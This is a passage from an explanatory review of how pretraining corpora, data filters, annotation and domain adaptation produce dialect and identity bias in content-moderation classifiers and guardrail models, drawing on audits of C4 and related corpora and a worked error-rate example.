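# Cultural and linguistic bias in pretrained language models used for content moderation, and what domain adaptation corrects

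## How moderation models are built, and how bias in them is measured

Content moderation means checking posts against an online platform's rules and deciding whether each post stays up, reaches fewer readers or comes down. Large platforms receive far more posts than their staff could read, so software checks them first. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes machine-learning classifiers, which sort items into categories, as the first line of moderation on almost all major platforms, including TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and X. People mostly handle appeals and edge cases, or label posts to train the next classifier.

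Engineers usually build a text classifier on top of a pretrained language model. The model's developer first trains it to predict words in a very large body of text, called the pretraining corpus, and others then reuse it for different tasks. The corpus consists mostly of filtered web pages, and it contains little minority dialect, little text in many languages, and one-sided portrayals of some groups. When these faults carry over into moderation decisions, researchers call it bias transfer. Before using the model, engineers adapt it with further training or written instructions, which is called domain adaptation. How much of the bias this corrects has become a pressing question as Meta and other companies move moderation to much larger language models. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions,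 lists bias among the known risks of that move and better moderation in less-resourced languages among the possible benefits. The Board also asks the public how companies should test and audit such systems.

### One post, from pretraining text to decision

Suppose a user in Atlanta posts, "My cousin go stupid on them drums, he be killing it." This is praise in African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans use and that some researchers call AAL or AAVE. AAE has consistent grammatical rules, and "be" here correctly marks a habit, meaning that the cousin plays this well all the time. Whether the post stays up depends on choices that several people made, some of them years earlier.

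The developer of the pretrained model, usually an AI company, makes the first choices when its engineers pick the text for the corpus and write the filters. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 researchers and practitioners, most of them specialists in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua and a few from companies such as Meta and TikTok. The Quechua researchers complained that companies rely on outdated Bible translations and colonial-era texts. One industry practitioner described a company that used an old Arabic dictionary because it had so little Maghrebi data. These accounts are recollections rather than measurements, but few outsiders get to see this stage.

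The developer also chooses the tokeniser, the program that splits text into the pieces a model processes. Common tokenisers split text according to how often strings of letters occur together, which works well for English. The Quechua word *rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", has three meaningful parts, *rima-* (speak), *-nqa* (future) and *-kuma* (emphasis). A frequency-based tokeniser trained on little Quechua text can easily split the word in the wrong places, and all of the model's later processing depends on those pieces. A Quechua linguist told Shahid and colleagues that a tokeniser based on the grammar did significantly better.

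Training on the corpus gives each word a numerical representation that depends on the contexts in which it appears. If "stupid" and "killing" appear mostly in insults and crime reports, the model will represent the drummer's post as closer to abuse than to praise, although nobody decided that it should.

The moderation team may next continue pretraining the model, training it to predict words in unlabelled text that is closer to what users write. *AfroXLMR-Social* (Belay, Azime and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) uses a broad collection of text from the target domain, which in that paper was about 3.6 million sentences in 14 African languages from X and news sites. Task-adaptive pretraining (TAPT) uses the posts from a task's own training set without their labels, and it takes much less computing because there is far less text. The team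 that collects the text decides what counts as the domain, and for the drummer's post it matters a great deal whether "social media English" includes Black users' posts. Scraping tools can also affect what is included without anyone noticing. Researchers told Shahid and colleagues that these tools often mistook mixed-language posts, or posts in Latin letters, for English, so a team collecting Tamil would lose much of the Tamil that people actually type.

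Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples of the task, here posts that annotators have marked as violating or acceptable. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, put harmful content at no more than 3% of tweets, so annotators labelling a random sample would spend most of their time on acceptable posts. Dataset builders therefore search for slurs and heated topics, and a word can become associated with the "violating" label partly because they searched for it. Policy staff write the guidelines that annotators apply, and the platform or its contractor chooses the annotators. One practitioner told Shahid and colleagues about a company that gave Kenyan moderators posts in Swahili dialects they did not understand. An annotator who does not know AAE may mark the drummer's post as an insult, and many studies of label bias have tried to count such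 mistakes. Where annotators disagree, engineers commonly keep a single label per post, which removes the minority reading from the data.

The finished classifier gives each post a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which the system acts. Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, lets its customers choose the threshold. Most set it between 0.7 and 0.9, Jigsaw said in VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*. A post that scores 0.74 would be removed at a threshold of 0.7 but stay up at 0.9.

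Meta's *How enforcement technology works* describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that uses that score to determine whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. The staff who design the second system therefore decide which of the model's mistakes reach a reviewer, but a reviewer who does not know African American English (AAE) will catch few of them.

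### Prompting a model with the written policy

The newer method doesn't use a labelled dataset. A platform puts its rules and the post into the prompt, the text that a large language model takes as input, and asks for a verdict. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) named the method in *Policy-as-Prompt*. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model built for this use, which takes a policy and a post and returns a conclusion with written reasoning. It is a guardrail model, a language model that developers train to label text as safe or unsafe under a written list of harms. With this method, a platform can change its rules by editing the written policy, whereas a conventional classifier has to be retrained because it has no access to the policy and can only infer a boundary from labelled examples.

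The large model now passes the drummer's post, with an explanation, if its corpus held enough AAE. Otherwise it misreads the post, and a better harassment policy helps little. Training can still depend on human judgement. OpenAI trained the internal tool behind its guardrail model by rewarding agreement with human experts, so a developer's experts take over some of the work that a platform's own annotators used to do. Neumann and colleagues add that the model developer's instructions take priority over a platform's prompt. Even the rules that a platform writes as absolute are therefore part of a hierarchy that it does not control.

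The wording of a policy can also change a model's verdicts, and the people who choose it may be engineers with no training in policy. Palla and colleagues at Spotify used 2,115 descriptions from users' playlist requests, which moderators at a music platform had labelled. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classify the descriptions under several versions of the same policy. Its average accuracy was 78.9% with a version that had altered punctuation and 79.0% with one that had tighter phrasing, but its verdicts on some requests differed between the two. The experiment did not test whether these differences affected one group of users more than others, and newer models may be more consistent, but the result is a good reason not to treat equal accuracy as evidence of equal treatment.

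The two approaches can also be combined. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still outperform its model, and that reasoning over every post takes too much time and computing. Internally, it uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that the larger model examines. A platform that copies this arrangement keeps the weaknesses of the small classifiers. If they handle a dialect badly, an insult in that dialect may never reach the large model.

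### Four problems that go by the name of bias

The model misclassified the drummer's post because its corpus held too little AAE for it to represent "go stupid" as praise. In principle, more AAE text would help.

A model can learn hostile associations with a group when it is trained on plenty of text about that group but nearly all of it is written from one angle. For example, it may link the post "Allahu Akbar, my sister passed her exams!" to terrorism. A practitioner at Meta told Shahid and colleagues that such Arabic phrases appear in Western media mostly in the context of terrorism, and that models learn the association from those articles, although people use the phrases for everyday joy and sorrow. Models can also learn hostile associations with identity terms, which are words that name a social group, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

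Labels can reflect one group's norms even when everyone understands the words. For example, a man might comment "Good morning sweetheart, lovely photo" on a picture of a woman he has never met. A researcher who works on Tamil said that the gig workers companies recruit, who are usually men, would rate a comment like this as harmless, whereas women who had experienced online harassment recognised it as part of a pattern. A classifier trained on the gig workers' labels will let the comment through, and that decision will count as correct according to those labels.

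Sometimes the policy does not fit the culture. A Swahili specialist told Shahid and colleagues that "fat" suggests beauty and opulence in Africa, while Americans hear body-shaming. If a platform bans remarks about body weight and an aunt in Nairobi writes "You have grown so fat, marriage suits you!", the platform may remove her compliment even though the model parsed the sentence correctly and the annotators followed their guidelines. The rule has to change, because more labels under the same rule won't help.

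Several of these problems can affect a single post. For example, a moderation system may remove a reclaimed slur, which members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility, as in "So proud of my queers today". The corpus may have contained the word mainly as abuse, annotators from outside the group may have marked it as hateful, or the policy may ban it whoever writes it. The user sees the same removal in each case, but each cause needs a different fix. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), which compares models' labels with those of human annotators, reports nearly identical demographic gaps in models of different design from different organisations. This suggests that the gaps arise before fine-tuning, in which case recruiting more varied annotators would probably not close them by itself. The evidence is not conclusive, because organisations may also share fine-tuning data and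 labelling habits.

### Error rates by group

To measure bias, researchers compare a system's decisions with reference labels, separately for each group. They mostly use two rates:

- false positive rate = acceptable posts that the system flags ÷ all acceptable posts
- false negative rate = violating posts that the system misses ÷ all violating posts

A group with a high false positive rate is over-flagged, meaning its members lose posts that broke no rule. A group with a high false negative rate is under-protected, because abuse against it stays up. In the first case, "group" usually means the people who write the posts, and in the second, the people the posts attack.

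A system can be both too strict and too lenient with the same group, because the two rates have different denominators and can both be high. For example, it could flag the exam post above but pass a comment that calls a woman in a burqa a "shuttlecock", an anti-Muslim slur from India that one of Shahid and colleagues' interviewees described. Muslim users would then be both over-flagged and under-protected. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports both faults in commercial moderation services.

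Changing the threshold does not fix this. Suppose the harmless exam post scores 0.74 and the insulting shuttlecock comment scores 0.30. Any threshold low enough to flag the insult also flags the exam post. The scores are in the wrong order, and only a change to the model or its input can reorder them.

Both rates also depend on the reference labels. If the annotators of the test set consider the "sweetheart" comment harmless, a system that allows it is scored as correct. Group error rates are a reasonable way to measure unfamiliarity and hostile association, but they will miss one-sided labels and ill-fitting policies unless someone relabels the test posts by a different standard.

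### A worked example

Suppose a system checks 8,000 posts in a majority dialect and 2,000 in a minority dialect. In each group 5% of the posts violate the rules, and the system catches 80% of those, so the false negative rate is 20% for both. The false positive rate is 2% for the majority dialect and 8% for the minority dialect.

The system wrongly flags 2% of the 7,600 acceptable majority posts and 8% of the 1,900 acceptable minority posts, which is 152 posts in each group. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rules, is 68% for majority posts (320 of 472) but 34% for minority posts (80 of 232), so about two in three flagged posts in the minority dialect are acceptable. Anyone who counted only wrongful removals would miss this difference and might conclude that the system is fair.

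The platform then adapts the model, perhaps with training data mostly from majority-dialect users, and the only effect is to halve the majority's false positive rate.

| Measure | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, majority dialect | 2% | 1% |
| False positive rate, minority dialect | 8% | 8% |
| Wrongly flagged posts, majority dialect | 152 | 76 |
| Wrongly flagged posts, minority dialect | 152 | 152 |
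| Accuracy over all posts | 96.0% | 96.7% |
| Macro F1 over all posts | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Minority rate ÷ majority rate | 4 | 8 |

Total mistakes fall by 19%, from 404 to 328, but none of the 76 posts now classified correctly is in the minority dialect. Accuracy and macro F1 both rise. Macro F1, a common score in this literature, balances missed and wrongly flagged items and weights every class equally. The classes are "violating" and "acceptable", not groups of people, so a high macro F1 doesn't rule out a gap between dialects.

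Residual bias, the gap in error rates between groups that remains after adaptation, has grown here by both of the usual measures. The ratio of the two rates doubles from 4 to 8, and the difference rises from 6 percentage points to 7. The two measures do not always agree. If adaptation had halved both rates, to 1% and 4%, the ratio would have stayed at 4, but the difference would have shrunk to 3 points and 76 fewer minority-dialect posts would have been removed. A study that reported only the ratio would show no change even though minority users would plainly be better off, so the error rates themselves are more informative than either the ratio or the difference.

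Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* recounts that the toxicity model Perspective did well on its test set, and Jigsaw had audited the human labels, yet users found that it wrongly flagged comments with identity terms. A second audit showed that most of the training comments with terms for race, religion and gender were labeled "toxic". Newer systems can also do well on average but poorly on some kinds of content. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes Meta's statement that its more advanced AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people "on average", and also reports employees' complaints that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English.

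## Audits of pretraining text: whose language is left out or misrepresented

In the example of the drummer's post, the model went wrong because its corpus held too little AAE. When a developer publishes its corpus, researchers can check a claim like this directly by counting how much text comes from a community, reading samples of it, and comparing what the filters kept with what they removed. OpenAI and Meta have not released the text behind GPT-4o and Llama 3, so *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) audited open corpora instead, including some whose developers set out to imitate the commercial ones.

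### From web crawl to corpus

Most corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes its monthly snapshots as partial samples of the open web, collected by a program that starts from a list of addresses volunteers first drew up in 2008. The archive excludes private groups and pages behind a login, where people do much of their everyday writing, so some dialect is missing before anyone applies a filter.

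The developer then runs a language identifier, a program that guesses the language of each page. The developers of C4, a widely used English corpus drawn from the April 2019 snapshot, kept a page only if the identifier gave it at least a 99% probability of being English (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, 2021). Text in dialect can fail this test. Blodgett and O'Connor, in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), found that a popular identifier classified two AAE tweets as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. For *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), Blodgett, Green and O'Connor read 300 tweets that the same identifier had assigned to other languages, and only 3 were unambiguously not English. Tweets are short, and C4's developers used a different identifier on longer pages, so they may have lost less AAE this way. The audits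 of C4 can't measure this loss, because even the least filtered version that Dodge and colleagues released contains only pages that had already passed the English filter.

For smaller languages, the identifier can also admit text in other languages. *GlotLID* (2023) describes a tool for identifying low-resource languages, which often confused English with Liberian English. The tool's training data for Gilyak, a language of the Russian Far East, probably included many sentences that were partly or wholly Russian. A developer who collects text with such a tool may have less text in the target language than the file names indicate.

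C4's developers dropped every line with fewer than three words or no closing punctuation mark, and every page with fewer than five sentences. The line rule would remove posts typed without closing punctuation, as many are, and replies of one or two words. Similar rules are still in use. *From Data to Device* (2026) adapts C4's line filter to German, and *FineWeb2* (2025) sets a minimum of 50 words per page for every language it covers. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an English pipeline in which length rules removed 40% of the pages in the pool and symbol rules removed 22%, while the list of banned websites removed less than 1%. Auditors have paid far more attention to offensive words than to length, although length rules can remove much more text.

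The last two steps are the blocklist, which removes pages that contain certain words, and the quality classifier, which scores how closely a page resembles text that the developer considers good. Some developers also filter by topic. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which presents a model for European languages, used topic filtering to keep propaganda out of the Russian text. A program sorted the text into 200 clusters by related words, and the developers removed those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, about 5% of the Russian documents. Much of that text may well have been hostile, but the step also removes what gay Russians wrote about their own lives. For a Tibetan corpus, *From Curated Data to Scalable Models* (2025) combines C4's English rules with a handmade list of sensitive terms. Outsiders can't judge what Tibetan speakers lost without seeing that list.

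### What the blocklist removed from C4

C4's developers removed every page that contained even one word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which a company had compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list contains "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs, including one that many Black speakers use among themselves.

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version that had gone through every step except the blocklist filter. The filter had cut the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million, removing about 8% of the pages but about 21% of the words. The removed pages averaged roughly 1,400 words, and the remaining ones about 430. Longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word, and a forum thread with hundreds of comments is removed if even one comment contains a listed swear word.

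To see whose English this affected, Dodge and colleagues used a dialect classifier that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had built from US census data and 60 million tweets with known locations. The classifier learns which words are more common in tweets from areas with more Black, Hispanic or white residents, then gives a new text a probability for each of four categories: African American English (AAE), Hispanic-aligned English, white-aligned English and other. Dodge and colleagues assigned each page to its most probable category. They didn't try to guess who had written each page, which they considered infeasible and ethically questionable.

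The blocklist removed 42% of the AAE pages and 32% of the Hispanic-aligned pages, but only 6.2% of the white-aligned pages and 7.2% of the rest. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of pages were white-aligned, 0.07% were AAE and 0.09% were Hispanic-aligned.

The blocklist explains only part of AAE's rarity in C4, and most of the shortage must come from earlier filters or from the crawl itself. Deas and colleagues later counted 447,032 AAE pages in the version without the blocklist and 280,604 in the version with it, a fall of 37%. AAE's share of the corpus fell from 0.11% to 0.07%, so even without the blocklist, only about one page in 900 would have been in AAE.

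The list also removed a good deal of text that was not obscene. Dodge and colleagues had a program sort a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law and politics. They then tested 22 search patterns for identity terms, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [ P(term and removal) ÷ (P(term) × P(removal)) ]

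The value is positive when pages with the term are removed more often than chance would predict. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had higher values than terms for race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 removed pages, the researchers judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

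The sample is small, but the same percentages are also the best argument for some kind of filter. Most of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" were what the list was meant to catch, and a model trained on all of them would learn the word largely from pornography. Removing them protects lesbians from one kind of misrepresentation but also removes some ordinary writing about them, because a word list can't separate the two. Dodge and colleagues concluded that developers shouldn't use blocklists on web text at all.

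They also looked for hostile associations in the text that remained. They put 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on one trained on C4. A typical question described an Arab woman and a Jewish woman in a class together and asked which was the bad driver. The model tended to link "Jewish" with good qualities and "Arab" with bad ones. C4 had a similar slant. Of the emotionally loaded words in the same paragraph as "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was 4.5 percentage points in C4's *New York Times* articles, and there was none in its Al Jazeera articles. This difference between sources fits the complaint of the Meta practitioner who told Shahid and colleagues that models learn about Arabic phrases from Western news. It also suggests that developers can change how a corpus portrays a group by changing its sources, although it may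 be hard to find a mix that is fair to every group.

In a sample of 175,000 addresses from C4, 51.3% of pages were on servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, although each has tens of millions of English speakers. These figures understate Nigeria's share because many Nigerian sites rent servers abroad, but Nigerian English is probably still uncommon in C4.

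### African American English in newer corpora

Deas and colleagues repeated the count on 12 open corpora, using the same dialect classifier. In most of them, African American English (AAE) made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents. The highest share was in RedPajama-v2, which its developers had filtered only lightly. The lowest, 0.0009%, was in FineWeb-Edu, a subset of the FineWeb corpus containing pages that a classifier scored as educational. AAE made up about 0.03% of FineWeb, so selecting educational pages made it roughly thirty times rarer.

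The researchers correctly call this underrepresentation compared with US demographics, but population isn't quite the right basis for comparison, because many people who speak AAE at home write their business's web page in mainstream English, and the classifier will count that page as white-aligned. Even an unfiltered corpus would contain much less AAE than Black Americans speak.

The team also examined who had written the AAE in C4. Three native speakers with training in linguistics judged 1,054 texts from the corpus, with and without the blocklist. In the filtered version, they thought a native speaker was unlikely to have written 51% of the texts they agreed contained AAE features, and most of those didn't look human-written. Some came from companies, such as an advertisement with the line "Ball out by clicking the link below". Others were forum posts that exaggerated the dialect. One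 text that resembled AAE was Hawaiian Creole.

Song lyrics were another large source. About 12% of the AAE documents in C4, and nearly 15% in the version without the blocklist, shared a run of at least eight tokens (words or parts of words) with a collection of hip-hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, since their collection was incomplete and a change of spelling would hide a match. But the figures could also be too high, because eight tokens may be only six or seven words, and some ordinary phrases that long will also appear in songs. Lyrics are real AAE, but they are a performance. A model that has learned "killing it" mainly from rap verses has seen the phrase next to a lot of boasting and violence, and relatively little everyday praise.

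The annotators also rated whether a text would be appropriate for a language model to produce and whether it reinforced stereotypes. They judged 28.9% of the AAE texts in C4 inappropriate and 24.5% stereotyped. Both shares were higher among the texts that the blocklist had removed, so the blocklist was partly effective, though it missed profanity that writers had disguised with asterisks or odd spellings. These percentages are weak evidence because the annotators' agreement was only 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotyping, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and each pair had only about 14 texts in common on these questions. The researchers deliberately defined the terms loosely to get personal reactions, so the percentages reflect three people's differing opinions about offensive text.

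Filtering changed the kind of AAE in the corpus as well as the amount. The team used a second program to look for 17 grammatical features. The drummer's post contains two of them, the missing final *-s* in "my cousin go" and the habitual "be". The blocklist made all 17 rarer, but not equally. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature before the blocklist and far less prominent after it. Since these features vary by region and class, the blocklist probably removed more of some AAE speakers' language than of others'.

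### How reliable the dialect labels are

Every count of African American English (AAE) so far depends on the classifier that Blodgett and colleagues built from tweets. Deas and colleagues checked the classifier by asking native AAE speakers whether the C4 texts it selected contained any identifiable AAE features.

| Classifier's probability that the text is AAE | Documents in C4 | Native speakers found AAE features |
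|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

Most of the classifier's matches were false in every probability band, and the share of false matches was highest in the top band. This is probably because many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names, such as Lil Wayne. A list of rappers consists almost entirely of words typical of tweets from Black neighbourhoods, so it gets a higher probability than a paragraph by a real AAE speaker, which is mostly words that all English speakers use.

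The documents in the table make up only about 60,000 of the 280,604 that Deas and colleagues counted. The rest scored below 0.5, and the native speakers didn't check them. They also didn't check the pages that the classifier had called white-aligned, some of which must contain AAE. The check therefore doesn't show that the true share of AAE in C4 is less than half of 0.07%, and the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, AAE would be common in C4 only if the classifier had missed an enormous number of pages.

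The native speakers' check casts more doubt on the classifier than on Dodge and colleagues' main finding. The speakers found AAE more often in the pages that the blocklist had removed than in those it had kept. If that holds beyond their sample, which they had weighted towards high-scoring pages, the blocklist removed genuine AAE at an even higher rate than the 42% for pages labelled AAE. That figure would be an overestimate for genuine AAE if the blocklist had mostly removed lists of explicit song titles.

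The classifier was trained on tweets, where lists of search terms are presumably much rarer than on web pages, so its record on web pages may not carry over to tweets. The 23% figure is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the many moderation studies that use the classifier on tweets. *AboutMe* (2024) uses website owners' descriptions of themselves to study which people English data filters remove, so it doesn't have to infer a group from vocabulary.

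### What quality filters treat as good text

A typical quality filter is a classifier trained to distinguish a reference collection from random web pages, and it keeps the pages that resemble the collection. For GPT-3, OpenAI's reference collection was Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Wikipedia editors and Reddit voters therefore set the standard for good writing, because the developer never defines it.

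Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and applied it to articles from US high school newspapers. These articles suit the comparison because students all over the country write about similar things for similar readers. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, though each effect was modest. The scores did not track whether a news source was factually reliable, which is evidence against the idea that the filter simply rewards accuracy. School newspapers are edited prose, and the result may not apply to social media, where the differences between writers are much larger.

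Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality. They took pages from RedPajama-v2 that the dialect classifier rated at least 0.8 likely to be AAE, and an equal number rated at least 0.8 likely to be white-aligned. Thirteen of the 16 filters scored the AAE pages lower. This is limited evidence of bias, because native speakers had confirmed AAE in fewer than a third of the C4 pages in the same probability range. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many of the "AAE" pages were lists of keywords, which a sensible filter should reject. The AAE pages were also about a third shorter on average. Two of the three exceptions were filters trained on Wikipedia, which is surprising given the usual criticism of Wikipedia-based filters.

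A second experiment used text of known origin: transcripts of AAE conversations, hip-hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest, and 12 scored the tweets above the lyrics. The experiment had no mainstream English for comparison, so it doesn't show whether there is a gap between dialects. But filters tend to favour natural speech, so the shortage is partly one of supply, since few people publish transcripts of their conversations. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the choice of filter.

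Quality filters remove far more text than filters that target harm. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied seven filters to English pages from an August 2024 snapshot and counted the mentions of named people each removed. C4's blocklist removed 1.6% to 4.2% of mentions, depending on the people's gender and origin, and three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1%. Quality filters removed 11% to 45%. The blocklist and toxicity classifiers generally removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men, while the quality filters removed more mentions of men. Pornographic actor was the most frequently removed occupation among Western women, so part of the gender gap reflects the subject matter of the pages.

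The quality filters were also poor at removing abuse. The one based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. The one based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the harmful ones. A developer who relies on them for safety ends up with a corpus that has a slightly higher share of abuse than before.

Outsiders can rarely repeat such tests on a commercial model. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on English language models and found that developers had become less open about filtering. Many recent reports include only a general sentence about removing unsafe content, and some don't mention its removal.

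### Filters and guardrail models on the same sentences

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) extended this work to guardrail models in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They ran four filters and three guardrail models on sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned a gender or a region of origin. The filters were C4's blocklist, the Hatebase list of slurs, the toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus, and HateBERT, a model further pretrained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrail models were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the academic model MD-Judge.

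| System | Flagged, cisgender mentions | Flagged, transgender mentions | Flagged, Central American mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 99.3% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 98.7% |

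The blocklist and all three guardrail models flagged transgender mentions at least roughly one and a half times as often as cisgender mentions. They also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men, with Llama Guard flagging 30.1% for women and 19.4% for men. Stranisci and colleagues argue that this excludes marginalised people first from the corpus and then from the finished system.

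The percentages are much too high to be shares of all mentions. In the earlier study, which used the same snapshot, the same blocklist removed at most 4.2% of mentions of named people. According to the paper's methods section, the researchers calculated the identity rates only from sentences that at least one filter had flagged, which can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose the filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about group A, 8 of them for sexual words, and 100 of 1,000 sentences about group B, 50 of them for sexual words. The blocklist's rate among flagged sentences is 80% for A and 50% for B, although it flagged far more sentences about B.

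The published numbers don't quite fit that description either. If every sentence had triggered at least one filter, the four filter rates for a group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77%. The denominator of these percentages is unclear. The ratio between two groups is probably more informative than either figure alone, but it can't replace a count of all mentions.

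The near-100% flagging rates for Central America look like an artefact. If these systems were biased against Central Americans, the toxicity classifier and the slur list would probably show it too, but they flagged only 8.1% and 0.2%. The blocklist, which consists largely of sexual vocabulary, flagged nearly everything, as did Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, two guardrail models that also flag sexual content. The third guardrail model, MD-Judge, flagged about two-thirds. The likeliest explanation is that most of these sentences came from pornographic or spam pages that use nationalities as search terms, perhaps from a few sites that repeat the same text. Stranisci and colleagues don't report how many Central American sentences there were, and all 17 world regions together had only 9,975. Pornographic pages may also account for part of the transgender gap. If so, the systems were responding to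 how the web sexualises these groups. An innocent page about a transgender teenager's school could still be flagged if it contains a listed word, but the table doesn't show how often that happens.

To check whether people would agree with the systems, two linguistics students decided whether they would remove each of 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrail models flagged, often for good reasons. For example, the Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, and one student pointed out that removing it would deprive people with the condition of health information.

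However, the nine-in-ten figure shouldn't be taken as an error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose extra sentences on which the systems disagreed, and whenever two systems disagree, at least one must differ from the human verdict. Two students also can't represent the groups concerned. They agreed on 85% of the verdicts, and they could judge similar sentences differently. They counted an advertisement for webcam performers as harmful objectification, but considered one for call girls in Hyderabad worth keeping for the visibility of sex workers. Finally, the students were deciding what a model should learn from. A person could reasonably want a racist sentence in a training corpus, so that the model recognises racism, and still want a platform to delete it.

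### From the corpus to the model

A model trained on a corpus with more of one group's language should be better at predicting what that group would write. *Sociolectal Analysis of Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 17 pretrained models, including BERT and RoBERTa, which many moderation classifiers use as their base. In an existing dataset, 307 people had supplied the last word of sentences such as "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to". Half of those who answered this one wrote "cry". The researchers divided the participants into 16 groups by age, gender, education and race, and checked how often each model's top prediction was among each group's most frequent answers.

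The models generally did worst for young non-white men. The larger version of RoBERTa scored 65.2% for the best-matched group and 58.4% for the worst. Bigger models scored higher overall, but the gap narrowed with size in the GPT-2 family and widened in the RoBERTa family.

The direction of the result is what one would expect from the corpus audits, but the data are limited. Only 47 participants were non-white, and several of the 16 groups had two to four members. A group of three can give at most three different answers to a sentence, so small groups may score lower simply because the model has fewer words to match. Participants also completed sentences written by someone else, mostly in neutral narrative English, so the test measures differences in word choice but very little dialect grammar. All the models date from 2020 or earlier, and today's much larger models may behave differently.

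None of these studies observed a moderation decision. The guardrail experiment came closest, but it used sentences from web pages and had no platform policy for judging which ones broke a rule, so it can't yield a false positive rate. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show a causal link even between C4's slant against "Arab" and the answers of a model trained on it. An audit of pretraining text also misses the effects of fine-tuning. Plenty of AAE in the fine-tuning data might make up for a poor corpus, and annotators who mistook praise for insult might cause a classifier to flag the drummer's post even if its corpus was excellent.

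## Controlled experiments: does bias from pretraining survive fine-tuning?

Researchers test whether a classifier inherits biases from its pretraining corpus by altering the pretrained model, fine-tuning the altered and unaltered versions on the same labelled posts, and comparing the two classifiers' mistakes. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) used this design in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* to test what they called the bias transfer hypothesis. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model's stereotypes carry over through fine-tuning into the classifier's decisions, while the weak form attributes most of the classifier's bias to the pretrained model and the rest to the task data.

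Suppose a developer removes a hostile association with "gay" from a pretrained model and then fine-tunes it on the same posts as before. If the strong form of the hypothesis is right, the classifier should stop over-flagging harmless posts that contain the word, and if the weak form is right, it should mostly stop. If hardly anything changes, the labelled posts are the main source of the bias. Several later experiments test only whether some bias survives fine-tuning, and a result can support that claim while contradicting both forms of the hypothesis.

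### Altering RoBERTa before fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on two tasks. The first was to predict people's occupations from over 400,000 online biographies. The second, which is much closer to moderation, was to identify toxic comments among just under 130,000 from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Annotators had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion. For this second task, the researchers examined 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim".

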